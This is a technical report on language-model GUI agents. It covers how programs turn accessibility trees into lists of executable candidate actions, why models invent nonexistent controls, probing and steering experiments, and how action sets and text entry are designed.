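# Restricting language-model GUI agents to executable interface elements

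## How a language model operates an app or a web page

A GUI agent is a program in which a language model reads a graphical interface (the windows, buttons and text fields that people use) and operates it step by step. The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as changing a phone setting or finding a used car, and the program taps, types and scrolls until it reaches the goal or its step limit. The language model does not need a script for each task. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea back to hand-written scripts for software testing and office automation, which someone had to update whenever a layout changed.

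A language model produces only text. Other software has to turn that text into a tap at some point on the screen, which fails if the text refers to a button that the screen does not have. One remedy is to list the elements that the agent can use on the current screen and let the model choose only from that list. This helps ensure that the chosen action can be executed, but the action may still be wrong.

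### One task on a phone

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests such agents on 116 tasks in 20 apps on an emulated Android phone. One task is to create a timer for a given number of hours, minutes and seconds without starting it. Suppose the agent must set it for five minutes.

The agent program captures the home screen and sends it to the model with the instruction. The model returns an action to open the clock app, and the program opens it. The program then captures the new screen, and the model selects the "Timer" tab, which opens a keypad. The model selects the key "5" and then "0" twice, and the program captures the screen again before each selection. When the display shows five minutes, the model returns a "finish" action, and the benchmark's own code checks the time on the display.

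So the agent goes round a loop of observing, deciding and executing. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes each pass with four quantities: the user's goal, the current observation, whatever the agent has kept in memory, and the next action. In the notation of Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, slightly simplified, a pass is

a ~ π(· | o, i, h)

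where o is the observation, i the instruction, h the history of earlier observations and actions, and π the policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action a. In the agents that matter here the policy is a language model with a prompt. The observation is always less than the full state of the device. A screenshot of the clock app leaves out everything that runs behind it.

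M3A, the agent that Rawles and colleagues built alongside their benchmark, is an example of this loop. Its prompt contains the permitted types of action, some guidelines for using a phone, and a list of interface elements. The model also receives the screenshot twice, once plain and once with a numbered box around each element (a set-of-marks). It replies with a short structured record containing the action and, if the action needs one, an element number. After the program carries out the action, the model receives the screens from before and after, and writes a summary of what it intended and whether it worked. That summary goes into the history for later steps.

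The last stage is easy to neglect. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source agents. In all of them, the agent's picture of the task no longer matched the live interface. In 119, the software did the wrong thing without any signal that would have stopped it.

### What the agent can read

The most obvious input for the model is a screenshot. It shows what a person would see, and nearly every application with a graphical interface can supply one. But a screenshot contains only pixels, so the model has to infer that a grey rectangle is a button, or that the button is disabled.

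Structured text fills that gap. On a web page, it comes from the HTML and the document object model (DOM), the browser's tree of the page's elements. On Android, it comes from the view hierarchy, the nested record of the components on a screen. Both exist to build and draw the interface, whereas the system exposes the accessibility tree so that screen readers can describe the interface to blind users. The phone agent in *ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026) relies on this tree because it lists the elements together with the operations they support. For the key "5" on the timer keypad, an entry might record that it is a button with the text "5", that it is enabled and accepts taps, and which rectangle of the screen it occupies.

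These descriptions have well-known weaknesses. In *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) write that they are redundant, since much of a page's structure is irrelevant to the task, and noisy, since they include styling and implementation details. On some platforms the structure is incomplete or missing. Sager and colleagues find that the Windows version is often poor because old applications and a variety of toolkits fill it in badly. But structured text can include things that a screenshot doesn't show, such as the items in a closed drop-down menu, so many agents read both the text and the screenshot.

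### Choosing an element or writing a target

After deciding to press "5", the model must identify that key on the screen. It can write a description ("the 5 key on the keypad"), which other software then has to match to an element. It can write a selector, an expression that picks out an element by its place or attributes in the page's code. It can also give screen coordinates or return an element ID, a short label such as 12 that the program assigned to that key for this step only.

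The first three are free-form control, in which the model composes the target itself. With an element ID, the model selects from the elements the program has already found. The benchmark *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* (2025) runs agents both ways. In its structured mode, the model receives the elements with their identifiers and clicks one by giving its identifier. In its screen mode, the model receives only a 1280 by 720 pixel image and has to supply x and y coordinates.

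A model that gives coordinates needs no list of elements, but it must locate them precisely. The phone agent in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) writes every position on a grid of 999 by 999, which the program then rescales to the real screen. On a phone with 1080 by 2400 pixels, the model's (500, 800) becomes a tap at (541, 1922). If the key is elsewhere, the tap misses, even if the model was right to press it. *D-GARA* (2025) compared two settings to measure the effect of having the model locate elements itself. In the first, the model chose the action from a screenshot and the program took the position from the interface's structure. In the second, the model also had to work out the position. Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model, lost almost 35% of its success rate in the second setting. A model trained specifically for interfaces lost less, so the loss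 depends heavily on the model.

When a model selects element 12 from a list, the program looks up where that element is, so the model doesn't have to locate it. But if a key is missing from the list, the model cannot press it, whereas a model that writes coordinates can tap anything visible on the screen.

### The actions available in a state

Let s be the state of the interface at one moment, and let A(s) be the set of all actions that can be executed in s. An action consists of an operation, usually a target, and sometimes extra content such as text to type. An action with a target belongs to A(s) if the target is an executable widget, meaning one that is visible, enabled and able to receive that operation in s. Global actions such as "back", "home" or "wait" have no target and belong to A(s) if the system will accept them.

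On the timer screen, A(s) includes tapping "5" and the action "back". It does not include typing a word into the "5" key, which is not a text field, or tapping an alarm on another tab. The set changes with every screen, so tapping that alarm becomes part of it once the agent has switched tabs.

An agent's output is inside A(s) if the program can read it as an action and that action is a member of the set. Otherwise, it is outside. This definition does not depend on the user's goal, so A(s) on the timer screen may well include the "Start" button, even though the instruction forbids it.

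The candidate list is a program's approximation of A(s). It may omit a control that works or include one that has just stopped working. It also can't list every possible entry for a text field, which accepts any string, so A(s) is practically infinite when a text field is present, and somebody has to supply the text. Zhang's *ScopeAct* comes close to the definition in practice. At each step it builds a finite set of executable candidates, and the model that picks actions must return either the identifier of one candidate or one of two signals, DONE when a subgoal is complete or BREAK to request help.

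Published definitions of a hallucinated action usually refer to the list, because experimenters can check actions against it. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) counts any action that does not appear in the supplied list as hallucinated. Under this definition, an action on a working control that the list had missed would also count as hallucinated.

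### Five kinds of error

The most basic failure is output that the program cannot interpret. For example, the program may expect an element number, but the model writes a paragraph about its plans or names an operation that the program does not have. In *LoWAgent* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, the browser returns an error message for any output outside its defined action space, and the model receives that message at the next step.

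A model may also try to use an element that is not available. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues asked a model to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. The model tried to type into a search box that was not among the available actions. Its output was well formed and would have made sense on some other page. The list of actions did include a link labelled "Shop", which would have opened the inventory.

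A target can also be present but unable to take the operation. *WebRetriever* (2026) records an agent that clicked the words "NVIDIA Corp" on a results page, expecting them to lead to a page about the company, but they were plain text. In a subtler example from Shao and colleagues, a desktop agent typed a WhatsApp message correctly and clicked where the send button was, but the agent's own transparent status window lay on top and received the click, so the message was not sent.

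Here, the term hallucinated action covers these last two kinds, in which the model outputs an action whose target is not on the current screen or does not support the operation.

An action can also be valid but wrong. In the timer task, pressing "Start" works as the app's designers intended but breaks the user's instruction. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) has a category for agents that use the wrong element when the right one is available, often because the two have similar meanings. Checking the interface alone will not catch these errors, because whether an action is wrong depends on the user's goal.

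Finally, a valid action may have no effect. *GUITester* (2026), which tests whether agents notice defects in apps, shows one agent repeating the same swipe three times in a task-list app that had stopped responding. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, 2026) ran three small models on live websites and counted the valid actions that left the page unchanged. These made up 34.2% of all actions for gpt-5-nano, 25.6% for claude-haiku-4.5 and 41.2% for gemini-flash-2.5.

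Choosing from a list addresses the first three kinds. A bare number is easy to read, an absent element has no number, and a program that checks each element before listing it can leave out those that cannot take the operation. This assumes that the list is accurate and current, and that something prevents the model from answering with a number that isn't on it.

Selection affects the other two kinds only indirectly, if at all. It prevents near misses, where the model picks the right button but its coordinates fall on the neighbouring one or on blank space, but it does not improve the choice itself. Aghzal, Stein and Yao observed that when models selecting by number were uncertain, they fell back on "arbitrary choices". A model that would have invented a search box now has to pick a real element. If that element is just as useless, the model has replaced an absent target with a valid but wrong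 action.

Coordinates also make it harder to distinguish types of failed action. A phone accepts a tap at any point on its screen, so if a model tries to tap a "Save" button that doesn't exist, the tap lands on the background and nothing happens. The same mistake would count as an absent target if the model had described the button, but with coordinates it looks like a valid action without effect. A low rate of invalid actions is therefore weak evidence that a coordinate-based agent correctly identifies what is on the screen.

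### How common element selection is

Sager and colleagues classified 87 agents from the literature of 2018 to 2024 and found that the most common way of acting, used by at least 56 of them, was to target a specific interface element. Sager and colleagues call this direct UI access, and they attribute its popularity to a balance between generality and ease of learning, since the model doesn't have to reason about exact positions.

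The figure overstates how many agents choose from a list, because direct UI access includes both agents that score or pick from the visible elements and agents that write an HTML identifier or selector themselves, which counts as free-form control here. It also counts research systems from a period when many models could read only text. Screenshots were already the most common observation in the papers from 2024, and Tang and colleagues describe the same shift towards models that read images.

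The newer count, by Shao and colleagues, covers 40 open-source projects in the versions current on 1 January 2026. Of these, 58% read only screenshots. To find a target, 38% mainly had the model produce coordinates directly from the screenshot, 23% relied on accessibility or other interface trees, and 25% used web page structure or a task-specific method. The rest added separate detectors or text recognition. The two counts do not measure a trend, because one covers research papers and the other GitHub projects, but element selection no longer looks like the obvious default.

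Sager and colleagues regard numbered marks on screenshots as a temporary workaround until models can predict coordinates well, and they recommend mouse, touch and keyboard actions for general-purpose agents. Some agents from 2026 can use both interface elements and coordinates. *ScopeAct* adds coordinate taps to its list of candidates, and the web agent in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) can click either an element referenced in the latest page observation or a point on the screen.

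## Why models name controls that are not on the screen

The controls that models invent are usually plausible. Many websites have a search box, so typing into one is a sensible way to start looking for a product. A model can produce that plan on a page without a search box and then write the action the plan needs. On the CarMax site, for example, the model tried to type into a nonexistent search box instead of following the "Shop" link.

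Phone agents make the same mistake. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to return to the previous screen. It reported a back arrow in the bottom-left corner, where there was only blank space, and tapped there. The phone's global "back" action was available and would have worked.

The user's wording can also lead to the error. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of an agent told to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to click a submit button anyway. The paper calls this a hallucination because the agent is wrong about the page. It would be a planning error if the agent were right about the page but picked a bad action. A candidate list can stop the agent from clicking a button that doesn't exist, but it may not correct the agent's belief about the page.

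### One small model on live websites

The most detailed evidence comes from a 2026 study by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, who examined the internals of a model as it made this error. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is open-weight and small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters. It attempted tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark on live websites, with at most ten steps per task.

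At each step, a program listed the actions that the page allowed. The prompt contained this list, the task, a simplified description of the page, up to three earlier steps, and an instruction in capital letters not to output any action that wasn't on the list. The model could fill in the text to type or the option to select, and could add an explanation. It had to copy everything else from the list, including the selector that identified the element.

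Over 300 episodes the model produced 2,071 actions, and 32.6% were not on the list. Some of these may have targeted working controls that the list omitted, but the most common pattern was an action aimed at a control such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find" that was not on the page. One invented selector was "Search make, model, or keyword", which reads like the hint text in a car dealer's search field.

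The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate state into the word it would produce if processing stopped there. In the hallucinated cases, layers 21 to 27 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers settled on generic labels such as "Search", "Enter" and "Find", while in the valid cases they settled on text from the page. The Chinese word for "search" often appeared a few layers before the English one, which suggests that the label came from a general concept of searching rather than from text on the page.

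### Predicting the error before the model writes

If the model settles on a plan early, its internal state might reveal the error before the action appears. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues tested this with linear probes. At any layer, the model's state at one point in the text is a long vector of numbers, h. A linear probe turns it into a score,

w · h + b

where the researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on steps whose outcome they already know. They trained on 1,433 actions and tested on 356 actions from other episodes.

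The best probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, reached an AUC of 0.80. Given one hallucinated and one valid action at random, it scores the hallucinated one higher 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes that read the model's state later, after it had written a one-sentence "thought" and was beginning to write the selector, did better.

A probe could reach this score by detecting that the model had already decided to invent a control, or by detecting the kind of page on which the model tends to fail. The score alone doesn't show which.

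Steering is a stronger test, because it changes the model's state and observes what happens to the output. The researchers added a multiple of the probe's direction to the state:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a unit vector pointing towards the probe's "valid" side, and α is the strength. The best setting, applied as the model began to write the selector, corrected 85.4% of the hallucinated actions and broke 7.0% of the valid ones. An action counted as corrected if the new action was on the list, whether or not it helped with the task.

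This result depends heavily on where and how strongly the researchers intervened. At the end of the prompt, the best setting corrected only 41.5% of hallucinated actions and broke 10.8% of valid ones. At the position that had worked best, doubling the strength corrected nothing and broke 96.9% of valid actions. The test was also small. The reported correction rates all fit a set of 41 hallucinated actions, so 85.4% would mean 35 corrected actions.

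The effect also weakened when the researchers changed the list in the prompt from JSON to numbered markdown. The same steering vector then corrected 58.1% of hallucinated actions and still broke 7.0% of valid ones. So the direction the probe had found partly reflected the list's format. Even with the numbered list, the model had to copy the selector character for character, so this test doesn't measure how well a model selects an element by number.

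### What the tests leave unexplained

The action list helped produce the invented action "Search", so the model was not simply disregarding the list. The researchers tested this by adding noise to the model's representation of different parts of the prompt. The model still gave "Search" a probability of 0.67 with noise on the task description, but the probability fell to 0.33 with noise on the action list. The researchers could not tell which of the list's entries or properties were responsible.

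In about half of the valid steps, the model chose an element whose selector it had already used in the task. Noise in the current list often left these choices unchanged because the model could also recover the selector from its history. These selectors were still valid, but reusing selectors could lead an agent to name an element that has since disappeared.

In another test, the researchers wanted to create pairs of runs that differed in only one respect, so that they could compare the model's internal states. They removed the valid action that the model had chosen and ran the step again. But the model produced a hallucinated action in only 38% of cases. At the next step, it chose the same action in only 28% of pairs.

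Removing the model's chosen action from the candidate list imitates a list that omits the control the model's plan needs. In most cases the model chose another action from the list, but in 38% it wrote one that was no longer there.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues also looked for a small part of the network that caused the error. Their best combination of changes to the network's components corrected 8.9% of hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. They concluded that their tools could detect and steer the model's decision, but could not explain how the model reached it. The evidence supports the account that the model commits to a familiar plan, but doesn't explain why it follows that plan instead of the list it was given.

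### Whether other models do the same

These internal measurements all come from one small model. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues write that even frontier models invent page elements, but the earlier study they cite, by Aghzal, Stein and Yao, tested only three cheaper models that were not the strongest available at the time.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on larger models in *MIRAGE-Bench*. They collected situations that tend to provoke hallucinations, froze each one just before the critical decision, and asked different models for the next action. In some situations the user's goal was impossible, for instance because the field to fill in did not exist. In these cases, another model, acting as judge, classed 55.7% of the actions from Qwen2.5-7B, 59.3% from GPT-4o and 45.7% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet as hallucinated.

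Larger models made the error too. The researchers chose the cases for their difficulty, and much stronger models have since replaced all three models tested, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary use.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues suggest that models name missing controls because they were trained for conversation. Filling a gap with a reasonable assumption often helps in a chat, but an agent that assumes a button exists will try to click it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing models with and without such training.

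Research on models that call software functions gives the probe result some support. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) studied such models, whose errors include invented function names and wrong values. They ran 18 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and trained probes on the more accurate ones. Most probes reached an AUC above 0.80, and probes on the largest models did better. However, the probes used the model's state after it had written the call, so the results do not show that the decision came early.

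An AUC of this size also means many false alarms. To catch 90% of errors, Yeats and colleagues had to flag 50–60% of correct calls from models with about 8 billion parameters, and about 34% from those with 70 billion. In proposals such as *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026), the system responds to a high probe score by blocking the call, asking the user to confirm it or prompting the model again, so false alarms would interrupt correct calls.

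The same experiments suggest that model size only partly explains the error. Of the 18 models, 15 invented a function or parameter name in fewer than 1% of calls. Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B and of similar size, did so in 0.4%. However, these tasks used clean function definitions instead of live web pages. I suspect from this contrast that cluttered pages and long machine-generated selectors make the error much more likely, but no experiment here varied those factors separately.

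### Which hallucinations a list can remove

Inventing a control is only one of the errors that researchers call hallucination. Jin and colleagues studied agents that read screenshots and act by coordinates, and sorted the agents' failures into four classes of perception error and four of reasoning error. Their definition of hallucination is broader than this report's definition of a hallucinated action. It covers any clearly bad action that the agent prefers to a better one, given what it can see, so it includes many valid but wrong actions.

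Jin and colleagues did not test candidate lists. The last column of the table follows from their definitions and assumes that the list is accurate and the program enforces it.

| Class | Example | What a candidate list can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Screen state | The agent acts while the page is still loading | Little, though it can leave out typing into a field that is not active |
| Element existence | The agent taps a back arrow that does not exist | The action, but not necessarily the false belief |
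| Element attribute | The agent taps a control that needs a long press | Operations that the element does not support, but not a misunderstanding of its purpose |
| Element relation | The agent picks the wrong slot in a timetable, or its tap lands outside the screen | Taps that miss their target, but not the choice of the wrong slot |
| Instruction | The agent opens the settings when the instruction is to click the first slide | Nothing |
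| Context | The agent uses an operation that the prompt does not allow, or acts against its own reasoning | Forbidden operations, but not contradictions |
| Logic | The agent goes back a screen to find meeting details, without a valid reason | Nothing |
| Fact | The agent confuses Parinacota, a village in Chile, with Paris | Nothing |

Only the second class of errors consists entirely of invented elements. A list of executable elements can prevent some errors in several other classes, mainly those where the agent misses its target or attempts an operation the interface does not support.

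The measured hallucination rates cover three agents, each with 7 billion parameters. Three other models served as judges, and the most reliable matched the human experts' labels 81% of the time. It detected hallucinations in 57.5% of answers from Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model. The rates were 54.5% for GUI-Owl and 41.3% for UI-TARS-1.5, which both specialise in interfaces. Another judge detected hallucinations in only 39.0% of GUI-Owl's answers. The questions came from a pool that Jin and colleagues had chosen because agents often got them wrong, so the rates should be much lower in normal use.

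Qwen2.5-VL's most common errors were element relation errors, which include badly placed taps. UI-TARS-1.5's were instruction errors, in which the agent ignores the step it has just received. Errors of logic and fact were rare. A candidate list would therefore probably help Qwen2.5-VL, the general-purpose model, more than the specialised UI-TARS-1.5, because it addresses some element relation errors but not instruction errors.

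Training can reduce these errors without a list. Jin and colleagues trained the three agents on about 9,000 examples in which the agent describes the screen, relates it to the task, and then checks its action before finishing. The error rates measured by the same judge fell to between 21% and 25%. Training greatly reduced several kinds of error, but unlike an enforced list, it doesn't rule any of them out.

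### Showing a list and enforcing it

The model that Aghzal, Geva and colleagues studied had a list of permitted actions in its prompt and was explicitly told to stay within it, but about a third of its actions were still outside the list. This could happen because the model was writing free text, and nothing restricted that text to the listed actions.

Part of the difficulty was how much text the model had to copy. A valid selector on one page was "interface jsx-326752785 wiki-section bold underlined", which is far harder to reproduce than a number. In the earlier study by Aghzal, Stein and Yao, hallucinated actions fell from 34% to 2% when the model returned an action's identifier instead of writing out the action.

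But an identifier is still text that the model can get wrong. Zhang, Sun and colleagues mention an agent that tried to click element 339 when the button's ID was a339, possibly because most other IDs on the page were plain numbers. To ensure that the agent stays within the list, the program has to reject such an answer or prevent the model from writing it.

Enforcement changes what the model can output, but the plan may already be made by then. Aghzal, Stein and Yao recommend giving agents a way to signal that the page does not match their expectations, for example by asking for clarification or making a new plan. On a candidate list, this signal would be another global action that the model could choose when the control it needs is missing.

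## Turning the screen into a list of executable actions

To build a candidate list, a program reads the description of the current screen, removes the elements the agent cannot use, and writes an entry for each operation the remaining elements support. This does not require a language model. For example, Zhang's phone agent builds its list with fixed rules, so the same screen and supplied information always produce the same candidates.

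### From the tree to the list

The program first reads each node's text, type, state and position from the accessibility tree. On the web, this tree is often much shorter than the page's code. In *Building Browser Agents*, a report on a year of running a commercial browser agent, Vardanyan (2025) describes a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two lines in the tree.

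Next, the program filters out elements that the agent cannot use. *From UI to Code* (Ma, Ye and Xiao, 2026) describes ADWISE, an agent that explores Android apps to find advertisements that break the rules of app stores and advertising networks. Before the model chooses an element, ADWISE removes any that are unclickable, off-screen or behind other elements. Ma and colleagues added this step because models tend to pick elements that look plausible but do not work.

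ADWISE found 60.5% of the 271 advertising elements in 100 apps, compared with 34.7% for the next best tool. This result depends on much more than the filter, and it counts advertisements, so it doesn't show how many hallucinated actions the filter prevents.

The filter can easily check whether a button is disabled, because the tree records this, and whether it is on screen, by comparing its rectangle with the screen's edges. It is harder to tell whether something covers the button. Rectangles often overlap because one element contains another, so the program also needs to know which element is on top. Vardanyan warns that if the tree does not reflect this order, the agent may click something behind an open dialog.

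A program can ask Windows which interface element is at a given point on the screen. *LUMOS* (Thota, 2026) proposes using this lookup to confirm that a planned click will land on the intended control. The lookup could also help filter out covered controls. If it returns a dialog at the centre of a button, the dialog is covering the button.

The program then determines which operations each element supports. A list may scroll without being clickable, so checking only for clickable elements would miss some actions. Zhang's program creates separate candidates for taps, long presses and scrolls, and adds text entry for text fields and adjustments for sliders, so one element can produce several candidates. The available operations also depend on the element's current state. For example, a list already at its end cannot scroll further down.

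Each candidate also needs a description. A button's own text may be enough, but on Android a clickable row often has no text of its own, because the words are in a separate node inside it. The program can remove such label nodes from the candidate list, but it has to read them first, or the row loses its description. Zhang combines the element's text, the app's description for screen readers, and nearby labels.

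Finally, the program gives each entry a short identifier and records which entry it refers to. *LELANTE* (Fatin, Al-Quvi and colleagues, 2025) does this in an agent that runs Android app test cases, such as deleting a contact. The model returns an element's ID instead of a description of it. The agent completed 73% of 390 test cases, but the paper did not compare IDs with descriptions in the same agent, so it's unclear how much the IDs helped.

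In LELANTE, an identifier stands for an element, while in *ScopeAct*, labels such as a0 and a1 stand for complete actions, such as "tap Save". A model that chooses the element and the operation separately can still combine a real button with an operation that the button does not support. Choosing a complete action prevents this error because the program has already ruled out such combinations.

For complete actions, the candidate list C is

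C = {(e, p) : e ∈ F, p ∈ P(e)} ∪ B ∪ G

where F is the set of elements that pass the filter, P(e) is the set of operations that element e supports apart from text entry, B is a set of text fields paired with the text to enter, and G is the set of global actions.

After each action, the program reads the new screen and rebuilds the list. An identifier from the old list may then be stale, meaning it refers to a different element or to nothing.

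An action may have no effect even when the list is correct. Ma and colleagues therefore combine the filter with a check in which ADWISE has the model compare the screens before and after each action. If the screen did not change as intended, ADWISE records the action as failed so that the model can avoid repeating it.

### An expense form

Suppose a user wants to record a hotel bill of 307.01 in the category "Travel". The amount comes from one of Zhang's examples, but the form below is invented. The keyboard is open, and the tree contains eleven nodes.

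| Node | What the tree records | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Form | Scrollable, not clickable | Keep for scrolling |
| 2. "Amount" | Plain text | Remove, but use the text to describe node 3 |
| 3. Text field | Editable, no label of its own | Keep for text entry |
| 4. Text field | Editable, with the hint "Name" | Keep for text entry |
| 5. Row | Clickable, no text of its own | Keep for tapping |
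| 6. "Category" | Plain text inside node 5 | Remove, but use the text to describe node 5 |
| 7. "Enter an amount" | Invisible error message | Remove, because it is not on display |
| 8. "Attach receipt" | Disabled button | Remove, because it does not accept taps |
| 9. "Scan receipt" | Clickable button behind the keyboard | Remove, because a tap would hit the keyboard |
| 10. "Repeat monthly" | Switch below the edge of the screen | Remove until the agent scrolls down |
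| 11. "Save" | Clickable button | Keep for tapping |

Five nodes remain. The program already has the values for the two text fields, and it adds five global actions. The model receives this list:

- a0: Scroll the form down
- a1: Enter "307.01" in field "Amount"
- a2: Enter "Hotel" in field "Name"
- a3: Tap "Category"
- a4: Tap "Save"
- a5: Go back
- a6: Go to the home screen
- a7: Wait
- a8: Finish
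- a9: Cannot be done

If the model returns a4, the program taps the centre of node 11.

Without these steps, the list would be much longer. In one experiment, Zhang replaced the usual list with one that offered a tap, a long press and swipes in four directions for every visible node, whether or not the node supported them. The tree for this form shows nine nodes with visible rectangles, so that method would produce 54 candidates before counting the keyboard's keys.

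All ten actions on the short list can be executed, but most are wrong as a next step. Tapping "Save" now would store an empty expense or produce an error message. Zhang's program catches some of these mistakes by refusing the model's first tap on a button such as "Save" if the program has not confirmed that the fields contain the required values. This extra rule depends on the task, so the program could not derive it from the interface alone.

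Choosing the category can also be difficult. In Zhang's example, the model that picks actions could not work out how to proceed with an expense form and returned control to a larger model. The larger model then gave it a narrower instruction, to swipe left once and stop without saving.

### One vocabulary for different operations

A user may ask an agent to press a button, tap a category or select a checkbox. On a phone, all three usually mean a short touch on the element. A normalised action set maps such wordings to one operation, so the program needs only one piece of code to execute them.

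*GUIPilot* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares Android apps with their designers' mock-ups and uses seven operations. Its "click" operation includes activating a text field, flipping a switch and ticking a checkbox. This loses little information, because the type of element determines what the click does. A slider or a text field needs a further operation, since a click doesn't specify the new value.

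The right operation for a verb depends on the element. "Select" can mean ticking a checkbox, choosing an item from a drop-down menu or highlighting text. Vardanyan's browser agent has a separate operation for choosing items from standard drop-down menus. Some websites build their own menus, which may not respond to that operation. If they don't, the agent has to click the menu open and click the item.

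Agents differ in where the mapping happens. In the expense example, the program has already written "Tap" into each candidate, so the model does not need to name an operation. When the model chooses an operation and an element separately, the prompt must list the permitted operations.

The table compares three published sets. The third is from *HyMobileAgent* (Hy Vision Team, 2026), which describes a phone agent that works from screenshots.

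| Purpose | Liu and colleagues, Android apps | Thota, Windows and web | *HyMobileAgent*, phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press an element | Click, long press | Click, double click | Click, double click, long press |
| Enter text | Send keys | Type text, replace text | Type |
| Move an element or the view | Scroll, swipe, drag and drop | Drag | Scroll, drag |
| Navigate | Go back | Press key, open Windows Search, open app | Press system button, open app, close app |
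| Wait or look again | None | Observe | Wait |
| Communicate with the user | None | None | Hand over control, give an answer |
| End the task | None | Finish | Finish |

The differences partly reflect the agents' tasks. Liu and colleagues' model only has to get from one screen to the next, so their program can stop when the screen changes, and the model does not need a "finish" action. The Hy Vision Team's agent handles whole tasks for a user and may have to answer a question or hand over control at a login page.

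Adding operations makes some tasks shorter but gives the model more to choose from. The Hy Vision Team left out operations that the agent can perform by combining others. It made an exception for opening an app directly, which saves the agent from searching the home screen for an icon.

*HyMobileAgent* also uses "normalised" coordinates, which are positions on a fixed scale from 0 to 1,000, like the 999 by 999 grid in an earlier example. They are unrelated to a normalised action set. The agent has a fixed set of operations but still uses free-form control for its targets.

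### Actions without a target

The filter makes some global actions necessary. In the expense example, it removed "Repeat monthly" because the switch was below the edge of the screen. If the agent could not scroll, it could never use that switch. Some programs attach scrolling to a particular element, as in candidate a0, while others offer it for the whole screen. Fatin and colleagues add scrolling and "back" to the list even if the app does not show buttons for them.

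The "back" action lets the agent recover from a mistake, but only if the model recognises the mistake. Fatin and colleagues measured how often LELANTE noticed a wrong step, went back and chose the correct alternative. It recovered from 78% of wrong steps with GPT-4o, but only 10% with the much smaller LLaMA-3.1 8B. Training the smaller model on examples from GPT-4o raised its rate to 55%. The models all had the same "back" action, so most of the difference came from how well they used it.

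A page may also need time to load. Without a "wait" action, the model would have to choose another action while the right control is missing. Vardanyan's browser agent can wait for a fixed time, or until particular text appears or disappears. Waiting for text is safer when loading times vary, but the agent has to know what text to expect.

The model also needs a way to stop. Thota discusses an agent that writes a short essay in Windows Notepad. Without a "finish" action, the model may keep revising the essay or typing it again, because every available action changes something. LELANTE's model signals completion by returning −1 instead of an element ID. This signal can be wrong, and a human tester checks whether the app has reached the intended state.

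These actions don't cover screens where the agent cannot make progress. ADWISE lets the model answer "index-none" if no listed element brings it closer to its target. In *ScopeAct*, the BREAK signal sends the problem to the larger model, which can change the plan or, if it finds no alternative, report that the task is blocked.

These signals should have distinct meanings. "Nothing on this screen helps" may only require going back, whereas "the task cannot be done" ends the attempt. For tasks that are possible but need a person, *HyMobileAgent* has a separate action that hands control to the user when a login, a payment or sensitive information is involved. If the list offers only "finish", the model must either report success or continue with an unhelpful action.

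### Text that the program cannot list

The program cannot list every possible input for a text field, so the simplest solution is to let the model choose the field by its ID and write the text freely. In LELANTE, the model's reply has a separate entry for text. The prompt permits text only for Android's two standard types of text field and requires a "no value" marker for everything else.

The list of executable actions restricts where the model can enter text but not what the text contains. If the model writes "370.01" instead of "307.01", the program can still enter it, and the action is valid but wrong.

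Some agents do not name the field when they enter text. *HyMobileAgent*'s "type" operation inserts text into whichever field is active. Liu and colleagues' tool first clicks a field and then sends the text. If the earlier click selected the wrong field, the correct text can end up there. Naming the field and the text in the same action avoids this dependence on the previous step.

The program also has to handle text already in a field. If the amount field contains "0.00", appending "307.01" produces "0.00307.01". Thota therefore has separate operations for adding and replacing text. Vardanyan uses a single operation with an option to clear the field first.

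Zhang uses a method called text binding, which prepares values in advance so that the model selecting an action doesn't have to write free text. A larger model reads the user's instruction and writes pairs such as "Amount: 307.01". The program compares the name "Amount" with the labels of the text fields on the screen. When it finds a match, it creates the candidate "Enter 307.01 in field Amount", which a smaller model can select like any other.

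If a name matches more than one field, the program keeps a candidate for each. A form with "Amount paid" and "Amount due" might produce two entries for 307.01, and the smaller model would have to choose between them. The list remains finite because the numbers of values and fields are finite.

The smaller model cannot retain or calculate values, so the larger model has to supply every one. This is easy when the value is in the user's instruction. If it is on a receipt in another app, the agent has to open the receipt so that the larger model can read the value and add it to the plan. Zhang's program enters only basic Latin characters, so "café" would become "cafe".

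Binding a value doesn't guarantee that it is correct. The larger model might misread the receipt, and the list would then include an executable action that enters the wrong amount. But the smaller model can no longer make typing errors, and the program can compare the field with the intended value afterwards.

Alternatively, the list could contain the keys of the on-screen keyboard. The agent would then need six selections to enter "307.01", with a chance of error at each one. In the instructions to the larger model, Zhang warns that the smaller one loses its place in sequences of similar keys, such as the digits on a keypad, and recommends giving each key its own subgoal.

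### When the tree is incomplete or wrong

Errors in the tree carry over into the candidate list. Missing labels are a common problem. Vardanyan found that even well-known form builders have unlabelled buttons for opening calendars and drop-down menus. The program can list such a button and give it an ID, but the model has no text that explains what the button does and may have to guess.

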